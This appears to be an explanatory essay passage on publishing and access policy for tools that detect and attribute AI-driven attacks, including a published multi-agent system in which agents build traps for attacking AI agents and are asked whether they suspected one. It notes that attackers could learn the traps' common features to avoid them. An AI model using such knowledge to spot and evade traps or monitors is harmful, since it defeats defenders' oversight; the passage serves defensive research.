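It is hard to decide who should belong to the group. Experts who advised on an earlier deepfake competition wanted journalists, fact-checkers and civil society organisations to have better access to detectors, but each new user might leak the tool. Restricting access would also prevent an accused party from testing it. An independent examiner could help by running the tool on attacks chosen by the accused party's experts and reporting the error rates without releasing the tool itself.

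### What researchers have released

Pasquini and colleagues chose to publish their code and the system of AI agents that designs new traps. In that system, one agent builds a trap, others attack it, and another judges whether the records are enough to tell the attackers' models apart. The designers then ask the attacking agents whether they suspected a trap, and use the answers to improve it.

They argue that defenders can keep replacing traps as the old ones become known. This should help against attackers who recognise a particular trap, but it may help less against those who learn what the traps have in common, since many traps require the agent to declare a name or write an explanation. Attackers can also run the published system to see what it produces.

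Dotter and colleagues published the design of their classifier and the settings of the attacks they used to train it. The risk was small because the attack methods and source models were already public. Cheng and Min also published code for tracing an attack to a customer's copy of a model, but their method depends on which pixels each copy masks, which the seller can keep private.

A reasonable policy would therefore depend on what the tool recognises. For public attack methods, researchers should publish the classifier and its training data, since secrecy gives little protection and outside testing would catch mistakes. For private attack tools and working decoys, they could publish the general method and the error rates but withhold the signatures and the decoys' locations. If investigators plan to use a match against someone, they should let that person's experts test the tool, or leave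 the match out of the case.
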